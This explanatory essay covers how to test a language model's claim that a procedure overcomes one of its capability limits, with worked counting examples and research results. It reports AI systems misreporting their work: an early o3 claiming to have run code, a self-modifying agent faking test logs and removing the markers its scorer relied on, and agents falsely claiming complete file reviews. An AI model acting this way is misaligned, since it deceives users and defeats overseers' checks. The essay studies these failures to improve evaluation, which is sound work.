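# Testing a language model's claim that it has found a way past one of its own limits

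## What the claim says, and why a good description does not prove it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It answers questions, writes code and works through tasks by producing one small piece of text after another. Such models still miscount, go wrong in long calculations, or drop one instruction when a prompt contains many. A capability limit is a kind of task on which a model, under stated conditions, fails more often than its user can accept. The conditions are part of the definition because a model that cannot multiply two long numbers unaided may do it without error once it has a calculator. Restrictions that developers impose for safety, such as a refusal to help make a weapon, are not capability limits.

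Models also write about their own capability limits, and they often propose a remedy. Suppose a user gives a model a list of library books and asks how many were published before 1950. The model gives the wrong total, and the user complains. The model replies that it tends to lose its place in long lists, that from now on it will number each matching book before giving a total, and that its counts are correct with this method. The admission may well be true, and the method (called "the procedure" from here on) is sensible, but neither is evidence that the counts are now correct.

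A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the surrounding software picks one, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text. With the usual settings the choice is partly random, so the same prompt can give different answers. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) drew five responses per prompt from each of three models in August 2026. Almost all the responses differed in wording, but the failures varied much less. Taking the best of five responses raised success by only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because a model tended to repeat its mistake in new words. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and the pass rate is the share of runs with an acceptable result. A claim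 to have got past a capability limit is a claim about a pass rate, so a single good answer is little evidence for it.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities, and conversations do not normally change them. If something has improved since the last failure, the cause must be outside the weights, such as the text the model is given or a tool it can now use. In the library example, the "from now on" resolution does not carry over to the next conversation unless a program saves it and includes it in the text the model receives.

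Many models now work as agents. A program runs the model in a loop, carries out its requests to open files or run code, and returns the results. The transcript is the full record of messages, requests and results. Agents sometimes report work they never did, but their claims are easier to check than those of a model that works alone, because a reader can search the transcript for an entry that matches a statement such as "I ran the tests again".

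### Kinds of procedure

The remedies that models propose fall into a few common kinds:

- A way of prompting. The model works step by step, or states the relevant principle before it answers. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gives the example of multiplying 742 by 89: first 742 × 9 = 6,678, then 742 × 80 = 59,360, then the sum, 66,038.
- A second look at the answer, in which the model rereads what it wrote and corrects it.
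- Written instructions or notes. The model writes down advice for later use, or keeps a running record during a long task. Agents can load such instructions from a file, which developers call a skill.
- Use of a tool, such as a calculator, a database query or a short program that does the counting.
- A change to code or training. An agent may edit the program that runs it, or developers may retrain the model or build a dedicated arithmetic module into it.

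A new prompt takes only a sentence to write, whereas retraining takes a developer's decision and a lot of computing, so most claims that an ordinary user meets are about prompting, rereading or notes. These are also the methods for which a fluent description is easiest to mistake for the method itself, because a statement like "I will check more carefully" may leave no trace outside the model's own prose, as a calculator call would.

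### Four questions

The model's reply about the library list runs together four questions that need separate answers.

*Did the model carry out the procedure?* A response may begin with a plan to number the matching books, then give only a total without numbering any. In that case, the response describes the method accurately, but the model did not follow it.

The model may actually carry out the procedure and still get the wrong result. For example, it may number the books from 1 to 22 but skip one halfway down the list, which makes the count wrong.

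A model's answer can improve after it uses a procedure even if the procedure did not cause the improvement. Say the model first gives a wrong total, then numbers the books and gets 23, which is correct. If it gets 23 in seven runs out of ten both when it numbers the books and when nobody mentions numbering, then the numbering contributed nothing. The first total was one of the three in ten that are wrong either way.

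*Does the improvement hold on new tasks?* Numbering might raise the model from four correct runs in ten to nine in ten on lists of sixty books, but not help on lists of six hundred or when the dates are in paragraphs of prose. The procedure would then have caused a real gain that does not extend to the user's next tasks.

Asking the questions in this order makes some sense. If the model never numbered anything, numbering cannot explain a correct total, and there is no need to ask about longer lists. But an early "no" does not settle the later questions, because a model can skip the procedure it described and still give the right answer.

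### Why stating a method and applying it can come apart

Developers train language models on text that is full of advice on method, including textbook advice to check sums, software guides that recommend writing the test first, and recent writing on the weaknesses of language models and how to prompt around them. A model can therefore produce such advice without having observed itself following it. If it writes "I lose my place in long lists", the sentence may come from what people wrote about earlier models, and the wording does not show whether it is also accurate for this one.

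Zhang offers a more specific explanation, which starts from the quantity that the main phase of training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. A passage on how to multiply and the digits of a particular product both enter the sum as tokens to predict, and no term requires the model's calculation to follow its explanation. Zhang therefore argues that a model learns to explain and to calculate as two skills, with nothing that automatically connects them.

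The direct evidence for this comes from one small model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction on how to do the calculation, the bare equation, and an everyday sentence containing the result. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and comparing these lists shows which texts it represents as similar. The instructions were separate from the equations. The everyday sentences were closer to the equations than to the instructions, so the separation is not simply between words and symbols. The finding is still modest, because texts that explain and texts that report a result differ in many ways, and two things can be separate inside a model while one of them guides the other. The formula also describes only one phase of training. Developers now train many models further with rewards for correct results, and Zhang leaves confirming that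 models built to reason at length share the constraint to future work.

The behaviour the theory tries to explain is easier to observe. Zhang reports that when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 is larger. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model gave a correct method (align the decimal points, then compare digit by digit from the left) and correctly compared the same two numbers as its example. GPT-4o also explained the method correctly but got the comparison wrong.

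### The tests

An anecdote about decimals doesn't show how often this happens. In a July 2025 preprint, Zhang also tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on multiplying two five-digit or two ten-digit numbers without calculators or code. In one condition, the models answered directly. In another, Zhang gave them a correct breakdown into steps, which they only had to carry out.

| Final answers correct | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
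|---|---|---|---|
| 5 digits, direct answer | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 digits, steps supplied | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 10 digits, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 digits, steps supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang separately asked the models to write the breakdown themselves. At ten digits, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it without error, even though they had failed the task all twenty times when given a correct method. Both models got 95 to 100% of the individual steps right at ten digits but went wrong in adding up the partial products. A reader who spot-checked a few lines would have found correct arithmetic and might have trusted the total.

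The five-digit results count against the stronger reading of Zhang's theory, that explanation and execution are wholly disconnected. A written method raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 10.5% to 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0% to 95%, so it plainly guided the calculation. The gain did not carry over to longer numbers, where the last step became too difficult. GPT-4o gained one correct answer in twenty from the same method. Zhang adds that under ordinary prompts, with tools available, all three models used a calculator or code for the multiplication and got it right.

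Arithmetic is an unusual case, since hardly anyone needs a language model to do it unaided. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, looked for the same gap in economic reasoning. The July 2026 study used the economist Harold Hotelling's classic model of competition, in which two firms choose their locations and prices, and customers weigh price against distance. Three of the study's eight questions required an inference from market data, such as working out a rival's costs from its prices. For these, Singh had another language model, GPT-5.2, judge separately whether a response identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. To check the judge, Singh scored a quarter of all the study's responses by hand, and 176 of those 180 scores matched the judge's exactly.

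With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right strategy in 8 of 27 responses (29.6%) and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini, which reasons internally before it answers, identified the right strategy in 10 responses (37.0%) and applied it correctly in 5 (18.5%). Across all five prompt formats in the study, GPT-4.1-mini applied a strategy correctly in 1 of 135 responses.

Even the better model's overall rates slightly overstate how well its descriptions matched its work. When a prompt format required the models to state principles, then make predictions, then decide, GPT-5-mini's rates of naming the right strategy and of applying it correctly were both 25.9%. Singh concludes that the gap had closed, but the study's table still lists a gap of 14.8%. Both figures can be right if the gap counts individual responses. In that case, the model named the right strategy but failed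 to apply it in 4 responses, and applied it correctly without naming it in 4 others, so the totals were equal. The other entries in the table fit this reading. On the same reading, only 2 of GPT-5-mini's 10 correct statements under the ordinary prompt came with a correct application. Equal totals therefore don't show that the responses with good descriptions are the ones with good results, which is what someone deciding whether to trust a description needs to know.

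Both of those models are small, and Zhang's date from 2024 and 2025. Vasileva's study includes a case with a stronger, more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt asked for seven sentences with mirrored word counts, so that the first matched the last, the second matched the sixth, and the third matched the fifth. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted the words, noticed that one sentence had eleven where it needed ten, and revised. The final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. The model did visibly carry out the procedure, apparently in good faith, but a program that counts words rejects the result.

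Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, passed the same test. It wrote four sentences, then repeated the first three in reverse order, which guarantees matching counts. The prompt did not forbid this. Copying accounted for 83.3% of that model's passes on this kind of instruction and at most 8% of those by Claude models. Anyone who judged the two responses by the quality of the method each displayed would have picked the wrong one. But this comparison uses only one response from each model, so it does not show how often Claude Opus 4.7 fails at this.

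The same study shows how an improvement can come from something other than the procedure being tested. Vasileva measured how many instructions a prompt could hold before a model satisfied all of them less than half the time, and tested whether having the model plan first helped. The control prompt allowed the same amount of output but didn't ask for a plan. Planning made no consistent difference, although two of the three models produced the plan every time. The larger output allowance by itself did help one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, raising its breaking point from three instructions to five. Someone who had compared the planning prompt with a prompt that had the original, smaller allowance would probably have credited the plan for the improvement.

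Some described methods do work. The five-digit multiplications are one example. Another is a correction pass in which Vasileva gave models their own responses to check and revise. The share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude Opus 4.7. (A rise from 40% to 52% is 12 percentage points.) A few second attempts failed to complete, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

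The same advice can help one model and harm another. When Singh asked for principles, predictions and a decision in separate phases, GPT-5-mini's average score rose by 0.31 on a ten-point scale and GPT-4.1-mini's fell by 0.40. Asking the models to commit to an analytical framework before solving had the opposite effect, raising GPT-4.1-mini's average by 0.21 and lowering GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. Asking them to argue against their own conclusions and then defend or revise them lowered both averages, by 1.47 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.57 for GPT-4.1-mini, though the second drop could be due to chance. These are mostly small effects in two models from one company, on eight questions about one economic model, but they are enough to show that generally good advice can still harm the performance of the model that recommends it.

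## Turning the claim into a prediction that can fail

"I now double-check, so I no longer miscount" is hard to refute because a wrong total can be blamed on careless checking or an unusually long list. To test the claim, someone has to write down before the first run which result would count against it. This means deciding details the claim leaves out, such as which model it applies to and how many wrong totals are acceptable.

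### A written prediction for the counting example

The following case is invented. A company keeps delivery records as plain text, one record per line, in files of 200 to 400 entries. Staff ask a model how many records a file contains, through a program that doesn't let the model run code, and the totals are often wrong. When an employee complains, the model replies that it loses track in long lists and that numbering each entry before giving the total solves this. The employee turns the reply into a prediction:

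| Part | What the employee writes down |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | The provider's full version name; default settings; no tools; up to 16,000 tokens of output; a new conversation for every run |
| Tasks | 200 new lists from a generating program, each with 200 to 400 unnumbered records, every length equally likely |
| Question | "How many records does this list contain? End with the total on a line of its own." |
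| Procedure | The same question, plus: "First copy the reference code of every record onto a new line, numbering the lines from 1. The last number is the total." |
| Compliance check | A program looks for the numbered lines in each answer |
| Verifier | A program compares the total with the number of records it generated; a missing or unreadable total is wrong, and the program also counts these separately |
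| Comparison | The same lists with the question alone, plus arms that control for the extra text |
| Expected result | About 40% right with the question alone, at least 70% with numbering |
| "Improved" if | The 95% confidence interval for the gain (roughly, the range of gains that the data leave plausible) lies wholly above 15 percentage points |
| Refuted if | The interval lies wholly below 15 points; if it includes 15, the trial is undecided |
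| "Overcome" if | The result counts as "improved" and at least 190 of the 200 totals are right |

The version name matters because a provider can change the model behind a product name. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers' program checked the model identifier returned with every answer against the one in their plan, and stopped if the two differed.

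The procedure needs exact wording because the model's resolution doesn't last beyond the conversation, so the trial tests an instruction in a prompt. "Number each entry" could also mean numbering every tenth entry, or numbering them in hidden reasoning. If the employee doesn't specify which she means, she could explain away failures afterwards by deciding that the numbering wasn't done properly.

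When people turn a claim into a prediction, they most often leave out the result that would refute it. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) included a "Falsified if" condition for each of their three claims about self-correction. One claim was that most apparent self-correction is repair of the answer's format, and a larger effect from changed answers would have refuted it. However, they added one rule for admitting data after auditing their first results, and they say this weakens every analysis that depends on the rule.

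### Confirming that the limit exists

The 40% in the table comes from a pilot, a small trial on separate lists. The employee runs the pilot first to find out whether and how the model fails at this.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows in particular conditions. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, where one success or failure does not establish whether a model has a capacity. A student may pass a test by cheating, or fail it out of anxiety despite knowing the material. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the source of both examples, argues that researchers studying language models almost always look for success without competence and neglect failure despite competence.

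For the delivery records, the second kind could arise if, for example, the question didn't make clear whether a header line counts as a record, the output limit cut the answer off before the total, or the model wrote "three hundred and twelve" where the checking program expects digits. Demands like these have nothing to do with counting, but they can hide what a model can do. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) gives evidence of this for smaller models.

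A user who cares only about performance is mostly right to do so, but the distinction still helps her see what to repair and avoid crediting the wrong remedy. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an automated search for better settings around a small model. The search started from a configuration that let the model reason within a tight token limit, and it found a "rescue", a second call with the reasoning switched off. Later audits showed that, in a corrected re-evaluation of the starting configuration, the scoring program could not read an answer in any of the 556 rows. The rescue's gain came from rows that had become readable. Switching the reasoning off from the start, which the search had never tried, was not meaningfully worse than the rescue and used less than half the tokens.

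A missing tool is easier to spot. A model that can run code will count lines with a one-line program, so the counting limit exists only under the "no tools" condition. If the company could lift that restriction, it should probably do so instead of relying on numbering.

The model's own admission of a limit can't replace the pilot, because it may be false. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), Llama 3.2 8B gave "What is the capital of France?" as a question it might get wrong by choosing Berlin, but it answered correctly when asked. Such judgements are also unstable. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), every model tested reversed its judgement of a task's feasibility in over 45% of cases when the task was changed slightly.

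Repeated attempts show whether a model cannot do a task or does it unreliably. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models 32 independent attempts at each of 100 tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, succeeded in 42% of single attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once. About three-quarters of its failed attempts were therefore on tasks it could sometimes do. A procedure that makes the model more consistent might be enough to fix those failures, but the tasks it never solves probably need something else.

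In the invented pilot, the model gets 16 of 40 lists right (40%). Two other wordings of the question give similar results, and every total is readable, so the limit looks real under the stated conditions.

### Leaving room for a gain

A 40% baseline is convenient because accuracy can rise or fall from there. If the model already got 98% of the lists right, numbering could fix only about four failures in 200, and it would be hard to tell a useful procedure from a useless one. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

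A floor effect is the opposite problem. When a model fails nearly every task with and without the procedure, the procedure may be worthless, or the tasks may be too hard for its benefit to show. Anyone who had tested only Zhang's ten-digit multiplications would have missed how much written steps helped with five-digit ones. A baseline near zero also hides harm, since the score has little room to fall. A very large gain would still show, but nobody can count on one in advance.

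Chen and colleagues required a baseline between 20% and 85%, with at least 60 right and 60 wrong answers on their development tasks. If a case didn't meet these requirements, they adjusted the difficulty or marked it as a floor case. *Experience Rot* (2026), a study of agents that reuse experience from earlier tasks, used 1,062 calibration episodes before the main run, with four rules fixed in advance. One rule would have applied if success with valid experience had fallen below 70% for any model and condition. Only one of the four applied, and it raised the number of attempts allowed on the earlier task from seven to ten. The employee could adjust list length in the same way, shortening the lists if the pilot score was near zero and lengthening them if it was near 100%.

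A low baseline can also make a procedure look effective when it has taught the model nothing. Xu and Chen tested Qwen3-14B on a set of multiple-choice questions about ageing. With reasoning off it scored 20.3%, and two configurations found by automated search scored 54.0% and 54.5%. The gains of about 34 points largely held up on a separate set of questions. But always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%, and on one group of questions, about mortality, the improved configurations answered "Yes" in 94.6% and 98.2% of readable answers. Similarly, if most of the company's files had exactly 250 records, a model that always said 250 would seem to count well. That is why the prediction includes "every length equally likely". With 201 possible lengths, a constant guess would be right about once in 200 lists.

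### The model's own forecast

When the model says that numbering "solves" the problem, it is making a prediction, which the employee can ask it to express as a number. Several recent studies asked models for such numerical predictions before the models attempted a task.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks and, separately, to attempt the tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models couldn't solve a task before giving their estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could do. In a second experiment, models decided whether to accept paid contracts that they could fulfil half the time. After seeing their own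 failures, they all still predicted success more than half the time, although some became less overconfident and turned down more contracts.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks and let the forecasting agent read the code but not run or change it. Suvarna and colleagues asked for forecasts based only on the descriptions of their terminal tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme test. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13, mainly because the problems were already solved or badly stated, and the model settled 9 of the remaining 87.

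| Model | Tasks | Actual success | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software changes | 35% | 35 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software changes | 22% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software changes | 27% | 37 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | 42% | 38 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 10% | 51 points |

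The rows can't be used to rank the models, because hard tasks leave more room for overconfidence. Suvarna and colleagues found that on a harder set of terminal tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. The conjectures also differ because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

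Whether newer models forecast better is unclear. Barkan and colleagues found that forecasts on the short tasks improved across newer Claude models, but not across newer Llama or GPT models. On longer tasks, reasoning models did no better than others. GLM-5.2 was the strongest of the three terminal agents and the least overconfident, but this comparison is between one large model and two small ones. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found that performance on a self-knowledge task was unrelated to overall ability or release date. I would not assume that this year's model can be trusted to forecast well when last year's could not.

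Forecasts are more useful for ranking tasks. Khaitan and colleagues found that a randomly chosen conjecture the model settled had a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than one it did not settle, compared with 50% for guessing. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%), but nine successes are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Forecasts cannot rank tasks when they are nearly all the same, as Gemini 3 Pro's were, averaging 99%. Asking the model a different question may help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of 12 models and 38 tasks, found that models' reports of the effort a task needed and of their own ability predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did.

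A forecast made before the run is also a prediction that anyone can score. The usual measure is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for task $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.351 on the conjectures. If the counting model forecasts 98% for every list and gets 70% of them right, it scores about 0.29, whereas an honest 70% would have earned 0.21.

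The employee should ask for two forecasts, one with numbering and one without, because the claim is about the difference numbering makes. Suppose the model predicts 98% with numbering and 90% without, and the trial finds 70% and 40%. The model was overconfident about both rates but underestimated the gain, predicting 8 points when it was 30. Neither forecast is evidence about the procedure, so the employee should record both beside their own expectation and use the runs to judge which was closer.

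### How large a gain is enough

With enough runs, a trial can detect a gain of one percentage point. For the company, that would mean one more correct total in every hundred, but with answers hundreds of lines long. Chen and colleagues set their minimum at one point for a method that revises only the answers a model is unsure of, and even then they found only one marginal case where it might be worthwhile. The employee chose 15 points because she thought a smaller gain would not justify the extra waiting and cost. Someone else could reasonably choose 5 or 25, but should choose before seeing the result, so that it can't influence the choice.

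"Overcome" needs a separate threshold, because a model has overcome a capability limit only when its failures fall to a rate the user can accept, here 5%. If numbering raises the pass rate from 40% to 70%, that is a large improvement, but the employee still gets 60 wrong totals in 200 lists. The model's claim that numbering "solves" the problem would then be false.

### Registering the prediction

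A precise prediction is of little use if the person who made it can change it unnoticed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists choices that researchers can make to get the result they prefer, including the model, the prompt wording, the settings and whether to redesign the experiment after seeing outcomes. Trying another version takes so little effort that these choices are easy to exploit, and outsiders can't easily detect it. The employee could try ten wordings of the numbering instruction in an afternoon and report only the best. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means recording the plan, with a date, before collecting the data.

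Some researchers deposit the plan with an outside registry. Others keep a local file and record its hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The physics-literacy researchers did this, and their rule was to leave the original file in place even if they later found a flaw. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) also uses "pre-registered" for local, timestamped files, and states that no third party held them. Such files offer weaker protection than a registry, but much better protection than relying on memory.

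It is stricter to test on something that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, 11 configurations and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, then ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Waiting for a new model isn't an option when the claim is about one particular model, but the employee can get a similar benefit by generating the 200 lists only after filing the prediction.

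If a test departs from its plan, the record should show how. *IatroBench* (2026) has a table that lists each registered test beside the analysis the researchers ran, including one registered check they never carried out. Xu and Chen went further and reported all the results of the last of their four studies as descriptive only, because they had failed to record one set of hashes before the first call of the replication run. For the delivery records, a dated copy of the prediction in a colleague's inbox would be enough, with any later change added below the original text.

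## Checking that the model carried out the procedure

The employee's plan describes the compliance check in one line, as a program that looks for the numbered lines in each answer. This would catch a model that says it will number the records and then gives only a total, but it would miss one that numbers the first sixty records, writes "and so on", and guesses the rest. The plan needs to describe more fully what the transcript must contain.

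### From instruction to trace

The check starts by splitting the procedure into steps that someone else could observe. Under the numbering instruction, the model copies the reference code of every record, numbers the lines from 1 without gaps, and gives the last number as the total. The numbered lines also have to come before the total, because lines written after it cannot have helped to produce it.

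Next, decide what trace each step must leave. In the counting example the trace is part of the answer. An agent's steps leave tool calls and the results that the tools returned. It helps to write down in advance what might pass for a trace but isn't one:

| Statement in the model's report | Trace to look for | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| "I numbered every record" | A numbered line for each record, before the total | A sentence announcing the numbering |
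| "I read all twelve files" | Text from each file in a tool result | A listing of the file names |
| "I ran the tests again after the fix" | A test command later than the last edit, with the output it returned | Test output in the model's own message |
| "I followed the skill" | A call that opens the skill file, then each step in it | A mention of the skill's name |

The last row is there because an agent may never open a skill that it receives.

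The tester goes through the model's report one statement at a time and looks for the trace that each reported action should have left. The tester then checks whether the report accounts for every planned step, because a report can mislead without containing a false sentence if the model skipped a step and didn't mention it.

The outcome is often neither a clean yes nor a clean no, so it is worth recording in more detail. Here are four invented runs:

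| Records in the list | Numbered lines | Stated total | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 312 | 312 | Carried out, total right |
| 287 | 286, one record skipped | 286 | Carried out with a slip, total wrong |
| 344 | 60, then "and so on" | 344 | Partly carried out, total right |
| 251 | None | 250 | Not carried out, total wrong |

A verifier would accept the first and third totals. But in the third run the numbering stopped at 60, so the model must have reached 344 some other way. If many runs look like that, the employee can learn little about numbering from a high pass rate with the numbering prompt.

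She also needs a rule for telling a slip from partial compliance. She might count a run as compliant if the numbered lines reach the last record and cover at least 95% of the list. That figure belongs in the written prediction with the other thresholds. Runs that fail the check should still count in the pass rate. A model probably fails it most often on the longest lists, so leaving those runs out would make the numbering instruction look more effective than it is.

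### Records that the model wrote itself

A model can report carrying out a procedure that it did not carry out. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, describes an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. Checking the list of available tools is enough to refute such a claim.

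The second case is harder to catch. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program and tests each new version on programming tasks. The agent was supposed to run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Sometimes it didn't run them and wrote a fake log showing that they had run and passed. The log became part of the model's input, and the model later treated it as proof that its changes had passed.

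Anyone who searched that transcript for "passed" would have made the same mistake. The compliance check therefore has to use only the entries that the surrounding program adds when a tool returns something, not similar text in the model's own messages.

Sakana AI also asked the agent to fix the problem, and scored it on how well it avoided inventing tool use. In many cases the agent proposed real solutions, but in others it removed the markers that the scoring function used to detect invented tool use, although its instructions forbade this. One such version earned a perfect score. The researchers noticed because they kept a record of every change to the code. Someone running a smaller trial can guard against this by keeping the checking program and the stored transcripts where the agent can't edit them.

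### Steps that leave no record

Suppose the model writes that it went through the list a second time "mentally". No tool call corresponds to that, and the answer may look the same whether or not anything like a second pass took place. Nothing in the transcript contradicts the statement, so it isn't an overclaim, but the employee can't count it as compliance either. She could ask for the second count in writing, but she would then be testing a somewhat different procedure. Or she could drop the compliance check and judge the instruction only by whether it raises the pass rate.

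Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but this text is not reliable evidence that a model carried out the procedure. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually drove its answer. Similarly, a model might write out a second count of the list and then give the total it would have given anyway.

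The employee can test this if her software lets her edit an unfinished answer. She takes a list of 312 records, deletes the last fifty numbered lines, and has the model state the total immediately. If the model gives 262, the total came from the numbering. If it still gives 312, the total came from somewhere else.

Even a tool record can't show that a model checked a file line by line, only that the file reached it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a single file containing a mathematical proof with a planted error and asked for the usual sign-off. Some runs certified the proof and stated that they had checked it line by line, but the wording of their reports showed that they had not. The reports restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without flagging the change, and described every step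 as justified when the faulty one was the only step with no justification. The researchers suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the one in the file.

### OverclaimBench

It is much easier to check whether a file ever reached the agent, and Smyth and colleagues built a set of tests called OverclaimBench to do this. It has five scenarios in which an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. Two use documents: a software team's backlog of 519 documents and a collection of 240 mathematical proofs. The others are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The researchers planted 15 defects across the scenarios, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.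 They asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to cheat.

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line coding programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four models with publicly available weights all ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The total was therefore 11 × 100 + 40 = 1,140 runs.

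An agent would have a good reason to skip files if they didn't fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The files did fit for the eight commercial models, since the largest scenario is about 381,000 tokens, or 76% of the smallest window among them. The researchers could not rule out that context limits affected the behaviour of the other four models.

The researchers used a lenient test for whether the agent had read a file. They counted a file as "touched" if a tool result contained at least one line that appeared in no other file of the scenario. A line returned by a search was enough, though a file name alone was not. Lines read by a subagent, a second model session that the agent starts to do part of the work, also counted. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of their lines, and the run counted as complete. Of all the runs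 that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Even so, 67.9% of runs missed at least one file:

| What happened | Runs | Share of all 1,140 | Share of the 774 incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

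The researchers call the last two groups misleading, and these groups together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Every model was misleading in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models varied more in how they were misleading. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 65.9%.

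In the most extreme run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. The silent omissions are more instructive for someone designing a check. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the model never saw the contents of 85 files. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in one run under the same conditions. It wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

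Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 720 of 1,237 planted defects (58.2%), about 1.8 times the rate in runs that touched every file (342 of 1,055, or 32.4%). The comparison pools five scenarios with defects of different difficulty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the unread files. The mechanism is clear enough, though, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

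A program computed the coverage figures, so the 67.9% involves no judgement by a model. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete runs into three groups, using the agent's final message, its saved report and the lists of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. When the researchers had it judge each of the 774 runs eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed complete coverage or merely failed to mention the gap, so they affect the 52.8% more than the 80.4%. This test doesn't show that people would have sorted the reports the same way, because it measures only consistency, and a model that misreads a phrase will probably misread it every time.

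#### The delegation experiment

If agents skip files because the collection is long, dividing the work might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude and three GPT models in 1,200 further runs. Half the prompts required the agent to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents, and the other half forbade it. The researchers checked compliance and confirmed that all 600 agents in the first group used subagents and none in the second did.

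| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

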